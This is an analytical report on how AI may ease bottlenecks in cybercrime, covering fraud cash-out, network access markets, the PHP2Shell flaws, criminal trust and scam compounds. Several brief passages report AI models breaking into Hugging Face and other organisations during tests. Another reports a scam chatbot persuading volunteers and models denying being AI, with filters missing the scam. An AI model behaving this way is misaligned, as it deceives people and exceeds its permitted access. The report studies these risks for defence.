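A thief can use a fake identity to open a bank account, but the bank can still freeze it. Suppose he wants to cash out 1,000 stolen passwords, which takes one transfer each, and each fake account survives five transfers. He needs 200 accounts, which cost $20,000 at $100 each. If AI cuts the price to $10, he pays $2,000. But if banks then freeze accounts after one transfer, he needs 1,000 accounts and pays $10,000. His gain depends at least as much on the banks' monitoring as on the quality of the fake.

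Recruiting mules could matter more. Recruiters have to convince strangers that a job is real, in good English and with a sense of urgency, and a language model can do that with thousands of people at once. If there really are 10,000 stolen passwords for each mule, ten times as many mules would allow ten times as many thefts without anyone stealing another password. However, only a limited number of people will fall for the story, and most of them can be used for only one transfer.

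Sellers who need card payments could use AI to invent companies, websites and paperwork for new accounts. But an undercover purchase costs only a few tens of dollars and can still expose such an account, and brand owners could use AI agents to make more of these purchases.

The case that AI eases the payment bottleneck is weaker for ransomware, where the victim can refuse to pay, than for bank fraud. AI can find the most damaging stolen file and write a better threat, which may raise payments from law firms and others with secrets, but it cannot prove that the gang has deleted its copies.

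Researchers could use prices to test whether this is right. If AI makes cashing out easier, buyers should pay a larger share of an account's balance for its stolen password, and mules' commissions should fall below 10%. Researchers would need the prices of completed sales, because asking prices misled earlier researchers. Van Wegberg and colleagues approximated these sale prices from buyers' feedback.

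Banks already hold better evidence. They could count the accounts that criminals open with invented identities and the money that passes through each one before it is frozen. Both numbers are needed because criminals who open twice as many accounts but move half as much through each gain nothing. A bank could also have testers try to open accounts and move money, some with AI and some without. If AI leads to many more ransomware break-ins while total payments stay near $820 million a year, victims' refusal to pay is probably what limits the gangs' income.

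## Getting in: whether attackers run short of victims

Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay, but a gang can make up for refusals by attacking more companies if it can get into them. Lyne and MacColl argue in their RUSI commentary that gangs already have more access than they can use. If so, access to a company's network should be cheap, and a gang that loses one route should soon find another. A sudden large increase in victims should also bring gangs little extra money.

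### Passwords, tricks and software flaws

Most intruders log in with someone else's password, trick an employee into helping them, or exploit a flaw in software that anyone can reach over the internet.

Many of the passwords come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy the logins saved on an infected computer. Access brokers package these logins and sell them to ransomware groups. Of the ransomware victims whose logins had leaked before the attack, half had the leak no more than 95 days earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual breach report.

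Attackers increasingly trick people by phone, pretending to work for the company's IT help desk. In the third quarter of 2026, phishing was still the most common way in among the cases that the security team Cisco Talos investigated (Johnson, 2026, *IR trends Q3 2026*).

Other firms get different answers. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). It was the first time in 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen logins. Sophos found the reverse in ransomware cases, where attacks on logins had overtaken software flaws (Palmer, 2026, *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware*). The table adds 2025 cases from the security company Rapid7 (*2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways*, 2026) and ransomware cases from Beazley Security, which belongs to an insurer (*Quarterly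 Threat Report*, 2026).

| Who counted | Cases | Stolen or weak logins | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | Less than 31% | 31% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents, 2025 | 43.9% | 24.6% |
| Beazley Security | Ransomware, second quarter of 2026 | 67% | 14% |
| Beazley Security | Ransomware, third quarter of 2026 | 47% | 28% |

The firms disagree partly because their categories overlap. If a caller persuades an employee to reveal a password and then logs in with it, one firm may count the case as phishing and another as a stolen login. The firms also have different customers, and Verizon counts every kind of breach.

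Verizon's figures cannot reflect the strongest AI models, because its data end in October 2025. Verizon blames slow repairs instead. The 13,000 organisations in its study had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to finish a repair rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers were therefore getting in through more flaws before AI gave them much help, as Lyne and MacColl would expect.

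### What a foothold costs

Basic access to company networks has become very cheap. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports prices collected by ZeroFox, which monitors criminal markets. The average price of basic access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to less than $500 by the third quarter of 2026. The login of a domain administrator, who controls a company's whole Windows network, cost about $8,000.

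These prices are small compared with what an attack can earn. In SaferAI's ransomware model, about one foothold in nine leads to a completed attack, so a gang paying $500 per foothold spends about $4,700 on access for each attack it completes. About a fifth of victims pay, and the median ransom is $400,000, so a completed attack brings in very roughly $80,000. For a gang that can already afford these prices, free access would raise profit by only about 6%.

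Growing supply explains the fall in price better than weaker demand does. Buyers may well want less now that so many victims refuse to pay, but then the number of attacks should have fallen too. ZeroFox counted about 718 claimed victims a month through October 2026, up from 573 a month in 2025, although refusals push up the number of victims that gangs name.

The trade in network access has also survived the loss of its main forums. Authorities seized the XSS forum in July 2025 and another, RAMP, in January 2026, and a third forum went down in March. Public listings fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to about 370 a quarter in early 2026. ZeroFox believes that the brokers moved to private channels, mainly the encrypted messenger Tox, and that some ransomware groups now find their own way in. In the second half of 2025, two sellers posted 79% of RAMP's access listings, according to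 Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026). Even so, the number of claimed victims kept rising after RAMP closed, so gangs can replace these suppliers too easily for them to be a bottleneck.

Rapid7's average asking price for initial access rose sharply, but this is weak evidence against falling prices because the sample of forums changed. The average across five forums was $113,275 in the second half of 2025, compared with $2,726 a year earlier, when 39% of sales fell between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. The later sample added DarkForums, which supplied 221 of the 530 listings. The average on RAMP was about $6,400. If the other forums had matched RAMP, the average asking price on DarkForums would have been more than $260,000, about two thirds of a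 typical ransom. Few buyers are likely to have paid that.

The price gap between basic and administrator access matters more. A buyer pays at least 16 times as much for administrator access, presumably because someone has already done the skilled work of turning an ordinary login into control of the network. Brokers also use a victim's revenue to justify their prices. ZeroFox expects access to software suppliers to sell at a premium, because one supplier can lead to many customers. Between August 2025 and June 2026, criminals using the name ShinyHunters broke into three such suppliers (Salesloft Drift, Gainsight and Klue) and then reached their customers' records. So a gang can easily buy a way into some company, but it pays much more for deep access or for a way into the companies it most wants.

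### The MOVEit theft

MOVEit is a program that organisations use to send large files, such as payroll records. In late May 2023, Cl0p began using a flaw that the program's maker, Progress Software, did not know about. Progress published a fix on 31 May, but by then Cl0p had copied files from many servers.

Many of the victims had never used MOVEit themselves. Cl0p obtained the details of staff at the BBC, British Airways, Boots and other customers of Zellis, a British payroll company that used MOVEit.

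Ransomware gangs usually contact their victims, but this time Cl0p posted a notice in June telling companies to email the gang within about a week to keep their names from being published. Cl0p may have had too few people to write to everyone, which would fit the strain that Lyne and MacColl describe. But it may also have had trouble working out whose files it had.

Coveware estimated that only about 2.5% of the victims of Cl0p's MOVEit campaign paid. At the midpoints of Coveware's ranges, that campaign had about 2,400 more victims than Cl0p's GoAnywhere campaign but only about 40 more payments. So about one in 60 of the additional victims paid, compared with one in five of the GoAnywhere victims.

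Police who seized the gang's servers could find out why from its mailbox. If Cl0p was short of negotiators, many victims who wrote to it would have waited a long time for an answer or never received one. If the victims saw no reason to pay, few would have written at all.

The theft harmed the public much more than Cl0p's income suggests. The files held personal details of tens of millions of people, and criminals had those details whether or not an employer paid. Extra access can do a lot of harm even when it brings a gang little money, so the claim that "access is not a limiting factor" may hold for ransom income but not for damage.

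### More flaws and less time to fix them

Since MOVEit, AI has made flaws much easier to find. Beazley Security counted about 37,000 newly published flaws in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 80% more than in the second, and attributes the rise to software makers using AI on their own code. Microsoft released more than 900 fixes in September, compared with 50 to 150 in a normal month in the past. Oracle's July update contained 1,448 fixes, three times as many as earlier updates.

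AI models have also broken into real companies without criminals directing them. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with their safeguards removed, and they used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Nine days after OpenAI announced this, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations earlier in the year. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own engineers, so the best models can evidently break into some organisations that are not easy victims.

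Criminals have used only a small part of this new supply. According to Rapid7's *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* (2026), there were 133% more new high-severity flaws in the third quarter than a year earlier, but attackers started using only 43 of them, 19% more than a year earlier and 7% fewer than in the previous quarter. The share of serious flaws that attackers used therefore roughly halved over the year. If attackers had been short of flaws, they should have used far more of the new ones.

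Attackers look for ways in that require neither a login nor a mistake by a user, as in 34 of the 43 cases. Criminal forums also had little trade in newly discovered flaws. Of 63 posts that Rapid7 collected, 41 offered access to a network and 14 dealt with exploits, mostly for flaws that software makers had already announced. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) similarly concludes that the hype over AI brought no major change for defenders in practice.

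A count of flaws can hide a large change in victims, however, because one flaw like MOVEit's can expose thousands of companies. Beazley Security's ransomware cases give a better idea of what happened to victims. They rose 38% between the second and third quarters, so for every 100 cases in the second quarter there were 138 in the third. If the shares in the table hold for all cases, the two main routes changed as follows:

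| Way in | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen logins | 67 | 65 |
| Software flaws | 14 | 39 |
| Everything else | 19 | 34 |
| All cases | 100 | 138 |

The number of cases that began with stolen logins hardly changed, and software flaws account for about 25 of the 38 additional cases. If gangs already had all the access they could use, exploited flaws should have replaced stolen logins and left the total about the same. These are the best figures against Lyne and MacColl's claim, but they cover only one firm's customers in one quarter, and Beazley Security could not always determine how the attackers got in. The figures also do not show whether the additional victims paid.

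Attackers have become quick to use a flaw once it is public. In 2017, attackers broke into Equifax about two months after the company was warned. For the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 reported an average of three days from publication to attack, with 71% of the attacks it tracked coming within a week. Three days is probably closer to the typical time than to a true average. Rapid7's other figures imply that a tenth of the flaws took more than 30 days, which would by itself bring the average above three days unless attacks made before publication pulled it down.

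Faster attacks do not affect all companies equally. Suppose one company repairs a flaw after 43 days, the median in Verizon's study, and another repairs it after 7. If attackers need 21 days to start using the flaw, the slow company is exposed for 22 days and the quick one is not exposed. If they need only 3 days, the slow company is exposed for 40 days and the quick one for 4. The faster attack nearly doubles the exposure of a company that was already an easy victim, and it makes the quick company a possible victim for the first time.

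### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The press called the flaws PHP2Shell, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) counts them among those that AI discovered. PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the problem for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), but finding a flaw does not protect anyone if nobody fixes it.

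Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers first tried to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that large-scale attacks began soon after the fixes came out. By 22 October, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency). Japanese banks went offline anyway, so the scare disrupted people's lives before any confirmed break-in.

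Four days later, researchers had proof that the attacks could work. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, machines that researchers leave open to study attackers. He had deliberately set up the decoys to make the attack easier. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also cites a Dutch laboratory that received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Only 171 of those addresses went beyond probing. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that the flaws had led to an attack on a European government agency.

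Many attackers clearly wanted to use the flaws, and they had plenty of targets. In early November, nearly 30 million servers still lacked the update, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The attackers apparently lacked a method that worked reliably on differently configured servers. Trail of Bits, a security company with expert researchers, had a private version that worked on ordinary setups under normal load, according to its chief executive. The obstacle in those first days was technical skill, which a better AI model could have supplied. This is the clearest case in the 2026 evidence of a lack of capability holding attackers back.

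Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said on 26 October that nobody was yet exploiting the flaws reliably and indiscriminately. He was probably right, but the security firm Dream had observed a more selective attack the day before, and the news came out by 28 October.

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an attacker with suspected links to China who targeted one manufacturer's firewalls. The attacker found about 19,000 of them on the internet and learned the software version of about 5,000. The attacker then cut the list to 240 by choosing four countries and a particular version, and took control of 25. Three of these belonged to a network affiliated with the U.S. government, and the attacker concentrated on them.

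The attacker probably had help from AI. Dream found Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool that used Chinese models, and the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. Dream said the attacker had built a private version of the exploit for this type of firewall. This doesn't prove uplift, because a well-funded espionage group might have done the same work without AI, perhaps more slowly. But the attacker did turn a general flaw into access to a sensitive network within days.

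On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another flaw that reopened the same route, and server owners had to install a second round of fixes. In December, Irei was still asking whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction. It was an overreaction if people feared that criminals would break into millions of websites within days. The firewall attack suggests that a small number of valuable targets faced the greater danger. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo expects new uses of the flaws for many months.

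### More victims or better defended ones

AI could bring criminals more victims of the usual kind (volume uplift) or help them break into companies they couldn't breach before (target uplift). A gang that already has more weakly defended victims than it can handle gains little from another hundred, but access to one bank or hospital group could be worth more than that whole hundred.

The evidence for more victims is stronger. Ransomware cases and claimed victims both rose in 2026, and software flaws accounted for most of the increase in Beazley Security's cases. These figures fit Murphy and Stone's prediction that companies slow to fix flaws would suffer more attacks. But they do not show that AI caused the rise, since attackers were already gaining from slow repairs in 2025. The gangs' income has probably risen much less than the damage, because basic access is cheap and MOVEit's additional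 victims rarely paid.

The evidence about better-defended victims comes mostly from attackers who were not after money, such as the spy who reached a government network through its firewalls and the AI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test. The evidence about ordinary criminals is only indirect. For example, the high price of administrator access suggests that they would use better ways into well-defended networks if they had them.

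If AI makes it easy to get from an ordinary login to control of a network, the price of administrator access should fall from about $8,000 towards the price of basic access. To detect this, researchers would need prices from private channels, where most of the expensive deals now take place.

Insurers could run a better test, because they often know how quickly their customers repair flaws. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that repair serious flaws within a week and 1,000 that take six weeks. Last year, attackers broke into 10 of the quick companies and 40 of the slow ones. If this year's figures are 12 and 80, AI has mostly brought attackers more of their usual victims. If they are 30 and 50, attackers are getting into companies that used to be safer. The insurer should compare each group with its own past, since companies that repair flaws quickly tend to differ in other ways,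 such as size.

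## Staff and trust

A gang that breaks into more companies needs more people to rent servers, answer messages, negotiate with victims and move the money. A criminal who recruits for these jobs cannot sign an enforceable contract or call the police if a partner steals from him, so he can run short of workers or reliable partners. AI can do some of the work, but it is less clear that it can make strangers trust each other.

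### The dull work behind criminal services

Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, studied people who run services for other criminals. They held eleven interview sessions with administrators of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks to customers with no technical skill. They then searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 underground forums for people describing similar work.

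The administrators spent most of their time on maintenance. They rented servers, moved when a hosting company banned them, and dealt with complaints when attacks failed. One spent hours at a time scanning the internet for machines that could amplify an attack, then filtering the results. He lost all motivation after almost a year and quit. Hackers gave the work little respect because they admire technical skill and notice maintainers only when something breaks.

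The longer workshop version of *Cybercrime is (often) boring* reports that low-level forum moderators often work for free or for about $20 a month. Few competent people are willing to manage a booter's servers, and when one of them leaves, the booter can quickly lose its reputation and customers. Server managers therefore look like a bottleneck for booters.

Collier and colleagues found that most groups lacked the skill to automate this repetitive work. They could buy software but not fit it into their routines. One group did write a script that spread customers' payments across many PayPal accounts and warned the administrators when an account was full. The interviews took place before chatbots could write reliable code. A model that writes and repairs such scripts would supply the missing skill, so better technical capability could relieve a shortage of staff.

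The interviews covered only English-language booters, and Collier and colleagues warn that boredom may matter less in established organised crime groups. A ransomware gang that pays well can probably keep people in jobs a bored teenager would quit.

### Shutting the booters down

If few people want to do this work, police can make it more tedious by destroying the results. Collier and colleagues suggest that takedowns may therefore work better than critics think, even when the sites reappear. A large test of this idea began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. A second round of seizures followed in May 2023.

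For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police and measured the effects of the site seizures. They combined about 47 million attack records from three sources with visits to the seized sites and the booters' own statistics.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses seized | 49 | 13 |
| Booters that came back | More than half, typically within a day | All, typically within two days |
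| Change in attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% | Minimal |

The booters quickly rebuilt at new addresses that closely resembled the old ones, but the new addresses received 80–90% less traffic. Even so, the fall in attacks lasted at most about six weeks. Some operators left the market, and forum discussions suggested that users felt less safe.

These booters had enough staff to put a site back up within a day or two. An AI agent that did it in an hour would have helped them little, because their problem was the loss of visitors.

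An earlier operation, the FBI's seizure of 15 booter sites in December 2018, had a similar result. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) analysed five months of traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers. They found that attack traffic fell only temporarily and that one booter soon resumed under a new address.

Discouraging customers may be cheaper. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's NCA bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that these adverts, which cost a few thousand pounds, kept attacks on British targets flat while attacks on other countries rose. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. For the 2022 operation, the NCA also set up fake booters that warned people after they registered, so customers could no longer be sure a booter was genuine.

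Police have continued to take down DDoS services. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice seized NightmareStresser, which had more than 550,000 users, after seizing a related address in 2022. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attacks have become less common, partly because of police work, but more intense, because attackers use bigger botnets and hijacked cloud servers. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the researchers say they would count it as a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and served only committed criminals. That would reduce the number of attackers, but those who remained could still do a lot of damage.

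### Trust without courts

Lusthaus, in *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025), asks how an industry could grow among people with good reason to distrust one another. Over seven years he interviewed almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals in 20 countries. He also used court documents and the archives of criminal forums.

A drug dealer can threaten a partner who cheats him, but an online criminal may know his partner only by a nickname, and the partner may live in another country. The online criminal can still flood the cheat's computer with traffic, publish his real name, or make a false emergency call that sends armed police to his home. The last two work only if he can find out who the cheat is.

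Most criminals therefore rely on reputation. A former malware seller from Eastern Europe told Lusthaus that a partner who has completed several deals is unlikely to disappear, because he will earn more by staying in business. Criminals also ask people they already trust to recommend others. But neither method works well on a forum with thousands of strangers, so forum administrators added four more:

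- Ratings and written feedback let buyers check how a seller has treated others.
- Vouching means that existing members must sponsor a newcomer, and they may have to compensate anyone he cheats.
- Arbitration allows a respected member to read both sides' chat logs and decide who was at fault.
- Escrow means that a trusted third person holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, usually for a fee of 3% to 5%.

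Escrow on a $30,000 purchase of stolen card data would cost up to $1,500, so distrust makes trade more expensive without stopping it. But escrow requires someone both sides trust to hold $30,000, and building that reputation takes years.

Darkode, a leading English-language market from 2008 to 2015, shows how well these methods worked. New members normally needed a sponsor and started at a low rank called "Fresh Fish". Lusthaus and the criminologist Benoît Dupont examined 160 disputes from a section of the site where members reported cheats. At least 91 were about sellers, who had typically taken the money and sent nothing or something defective, while only 12 were about buyers who had not paid in full. The median loss was $300.

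The administrators banned the accused in 20 cases, suspended him in 2 and made him pay compensation in 15. The other 123 cases had none of these outcomes, although some ended with a milder penalty, such as a place on a list of members with a bad reputation. Lusthaus points out that ordinary courts also resolve only a small share of complaints. He finds stronger evidence in the history of cybercrime. In the 1990s most cybercriminals worked alone, and cooperation grew after forums replaced chat rooms, which kept no record of how people had behaved. But the number of people and the amount of money online were also growing, so forums may explain only part of the increase in cooperation.

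The effects of police damaging that trust are more convincing evidence. In the mid-2000s an FBI agent, Keith Mularski, joined a market called DarkMarket under a false name and became an administrator. After the arrests that followed, many experienced criminals left the big forums for small groups of people they knew. Others worked together in person, where partners know each other's faces and can use violence. Small groups are safer, but they give a criminal fewer suppliers and customers.

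### The attack on LockBit's name

Affiliates worked with the ransomware group LockBit because they expected it to pay them and keep their identities secret. In January 2024 an access broker complained on the XSS forum that LockBit's spokesman, known as LockBitSupp, had refused to pay him his share of a ransom. The forum's arbitrator sided with the broker, and both XSS and Exploit, another large forum, banned LockBitSupp.

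The NCA and its partners seized LockBit's servers the next month. They kept the gang's leak site online and used its page design and countdown clocks to publish information about the gang. Affiliates who logged in found a message saying that police had their details. In May the NCA identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity.

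By then, according to the NCA, the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. The operation badly damaged one brand, but most of the people who had worked for it remained free. Affiliates can move to another programme, and ransomware gangs as a whole claimed more victims in 2026 than in 2025.

The seized records are also some of the best evidence on how much good tools help. All 194 affiliates could use the same ransomware. The NCA found that 148 built attacks, 119 began negotiating with a victim, and only about 80 appear to have received a ransom. The others may have been bad at breaking in, chosen the wrong victims or given up. The figures do not show what the bottleneck was, but access to good ransomware was clearly not enough to make money.

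### Why a scammer might want fewer replies

A criminal who is short of staff can also try to waste less of its time. Cormac Herley, who co-wrote the study of stolen passwords, argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) that an absurd story about a foreign fortune helps scammers do this. Sending millions of emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long conversation. The absurd story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so the few who reply are more likely to pay.

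Suppose a scammer can send a million copies of either a plausible email or an absurd one, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 10 | 5 |
| Takings | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $30 of labour | −$10,000 | $8,500 |
| Profit if each reply costs $0.50 | $19,500 | $9,975 |

At the price of human labor, the scammer sends the absurd email, and five people who would have fallen for the plausible one keep their money. If a chatbot handles the replies for $0.50 each, he sends the plausible email and defrauds all ten. He switches once a reply costs less than about $10.50. The number of victims doubles even though he sends no more emails and has no new hacking skill.

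Herley inferred scammers' reasons for writing as they did from the costs of the business, without asking them. But people who have worked in large scam operations describe similar filtering, as in the next case.

### Scam compounds

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a stranger befriends someone online, often posing as a possible partner, and weeks later persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Much of it comes from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs force people to work. In August 2023 the United Nations human rights office estimated that gangs were holding at least 120,000 people this way in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. These rough figures predate several large raids.

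Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists.

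According to the interviews, the fraud has three stages. In the "hook", workers message large numbers of strangers and find out each person's job, family background and investment experience. The team drops people who have little money or seem suspicious. In the "line", workers follow a script for weeks to build trust. In the "sinker", senior staff take over, show the victim false profits and press for larger deposits.

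In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87%, or about 260 people, wrote messages for the first two stages. The other 40 or so handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. A trafficking survivor recalled his team leader saying that a copy of an investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200. A cheaper way to hold conversations could have cut such a gang's costs far more than a better programmer, who would have saved it almost nothing.

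The gangs solve their staffing problem by force. Managers threaten or beat workers who miss their quotas and keep them in debt with invented charges, including one for "breathing seaside air". Violence also solves part of the trust problem, because workers have little chance to cheat managers who can see and hurt them. But each gang has to house, feed and guard hundreds of people in a building that police can raid.

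### Chatbots in place of workers

AI may be able to relieve a shortage of staff more directly than any other shortage. Almost all the work of the 260 message writers is scripted text. A chatbot can write in many languages and work all night, and it does not have to be kept from escaping. If labour limits these scams, AI could increase them without being any better at hacking.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could do a scammer's work. They told 22 volunteers that they would spend a week getting to know two people on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day each. One of the two was actually a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model from Anthropic. It made typing mistakes, paused before answering and started conversations itself. The program and the human partner both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, and on the seventh day each asked the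 volunteer to install a harmless app.

The volunteers trusted the program more than the human partner, according to standard questionnaires. A gap that large would have appeared by chance less than 1% of the time if they had trusted both equally. They also sent the program 70% to 80% of their messages. About 46% installed the app when the program suggested it, compared with 18% when the human partner did.

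In a group of 22, those percentages mean that about 10 people obeyed the program and 4 obeyed the human. The strength of that result depends on how many volunteers installed both apps. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the program, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, it would arise about 18% of the time. The human also asked volunteers to install a puzzle game, while the program asked them to install a productivity tool, so some may have preferred one app to the other.

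The human partners were university employees with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, who have months of practice and are driven by fear, would probably do better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. And because the volunteers had agreed to chat every day, the experiment could not test the hook, the stage at which most real targets stop replying.

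After Gressel and colleagues told 22 volunteers that one of their partners had been a program, 20 correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this mainly to hindsight, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers. The volunteers had probably noticed clues and explained them away, so people who expect to meet chatbots may be harder to fool.

The experiment's comparison also differs from the choice real gangs face. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all said workers used ChatGPT daily to polish, translate or draft messages. The uplift from a fully automated scammer is therefore its advantage over a person who already has a chatbot, and that advantage is probably smaller than the experiment suggests.

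None of the insiders reported a gang that had automated the whole trust-building stage. They said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. That may change, since models keep getting cheaper and a gang with no compound has fewer places for police to raid. Automation could also reduce the harm to workers while increasing the harm to fraud victims, so counting only the money lost would miss part of its effect.

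Senior staff could still limit how many victims a gang can defraud. Insiders consistently said that gangs would not trust a program with the final stage, which depends on reading a victim's doubts and responding quickly. If 260 chat workers already bring in as many victims as the senior staff can handle, more conversations would help the gang mainly by letting it send them only the richest victims.

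Existing safeguards did little to prevent this use. Gressel and colleagues gave three leading models the program's instructions and repeatedly asked whether they were AI, which the models denied every time. The researchers also generated 250 romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three companies' content filters. The filters sometimes flagged innocent remarks but never detected the scam, because its early stages consist of friendly conversation.

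### Whether a smaller gang needs less trust

A gang that replaces workers with software has fewer people who could betray it. Suppose each accomplice has a 5% chance each year of leading police to the boss. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is 63% with nine accomplices and 90% with two.

AI most easily replaces the people a scam boss least needs to trust. Workers in scam compounds write messages under guard and hand each victim over to senior staff before any serious money moves. The senior staff who take and launder the deposits know far more and could steal far more, and they would remain. If a gang cut its staff from 300 to 40, it might still have to trust almost as many people with money.

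AI may do more to reduce the need for trust between strangers who trade. Of the 160 Darkode disputes, 23 were about defective or incomplete products and 11 about poor customer support. A criminal who can have a model write and fix his malware doesn't have to trust a seller or pay an escrow fee. He still needs other people for stolen passwords, money mules and laundering, and a model cannot invent a working login to a real company.

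AI could also make the remaining deals riskier. Darkode members judged one another partly by how long they had been on the forum, how much they had posted and what others had written about them. A language model could run dozens of fake members who post for months and praise one another. Police could use the same method, whereas Mularski had to play his part himself. If criminals stopped believing what they read on forums, they would probably retreat into small groups again and rely more on the reputations of people they had known for years.

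Criminals who replace staff with a commercial chatbot also have to trust the company that runs it. Compound managers feared government surveillance and told workers to avoid Chinese models. Most of the 34 insiders said workers reached ChatGPT through software that hid their location. A gang can avoid this risk by running a model on its own machines, but then it needs someone competent to look after the servers, the kind of worker the booters could not keep.

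Seized records could separate the two effects. If AI is replacing staff, gangs should employ fewer chat workers per million dollars they take, while the number of senior staff stays about the same. If AI is also reducing the need for trust, criminals would have less to buy from strangers, so they should pay less in escrow fees on forums, and fewer newcomers should look for sponsors.

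## Reaching victims and audiences

A gang that runs more chatbots also needs more people to answer them. The volunteers in the romance-baiting experiment had agreed to chat before it began, but real scammers have to find strangers. Their messages must get past filters, get noticed and persuade the recipient to act, and most potential victims are lost at each step.

### Twelve million emails for one sale

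The clearest measurement of these losses comes from a study of Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam. Storm's controllers passed orders to the infected machines through relay computers. In spring 2008, a team of computer scientists ran eight of the relays and changed the links in the orders, so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the advertised sites. Some of the emails promoted an online pharmacy, and others announced an electronic postcard, which was really a program that added the reader's computer to Storm.

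| Stage | Pharmacy emails | Postcard emails |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Led to a visit | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Led to a purchase, or to running the program | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy needed 12.4 million emails for each attempted purchase. The researchers counted attempts because the copied shop showed an error at checkout. About one pharmacy visitor in 376 tried to buy something, while one postcard visitor in 12 ran the program, probably because the program was free.

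The 28 orders came to $2,732. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails, so hiring one for this campaign would have cost more than $25,000. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were promoting the pharmacy themselves, because hardly anyone else could have sent the emails cheaply enough to make a profit.

Better writing would not have made the campaign profitable for an advertiser who paid those prices, since doubling sales would have brought in only about $5,500. Getting more emails past spam filters offered far more room for improvement. Gmail let only about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' test accounts reach the inbox, and Hotmail let none through. At Gmail's rate, the whole campaign would have put about 24,000 emails in inboxes. Since more than 10,000 people visited the site, most of them probably used mail services with weaker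 filters.

A language model that words every email differently might get past a filter that looks for repeated text. But many mail services also refuse messages from computers with a record of sending spam, and machines in the Storm botnet had less success at most of these services once they appeared on a widely used blocklist. To get around that, a spammer needs fresh computers or accounts with a good reputation, and better writing doesn't provide either.

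The researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and the figures are now 18 years old. They are most useful for showing where a spam campaign loses its audience.

### The advertisers who found the buyers

The pharmacies relied on affiliates to find customers and paid them a commission on each sale. During a feud between two Russian pharmacy businesses, records from both sides leaked. McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues used these records in *PharmaLeaks* to study three programmes with more than $185 million in sales between 2007 and 2010. The records included every test purchase the researchers had made earlier, which is good evidence that the leaks were genuine.

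| Programme | Who could join | Active affiliates | Median commission per year |
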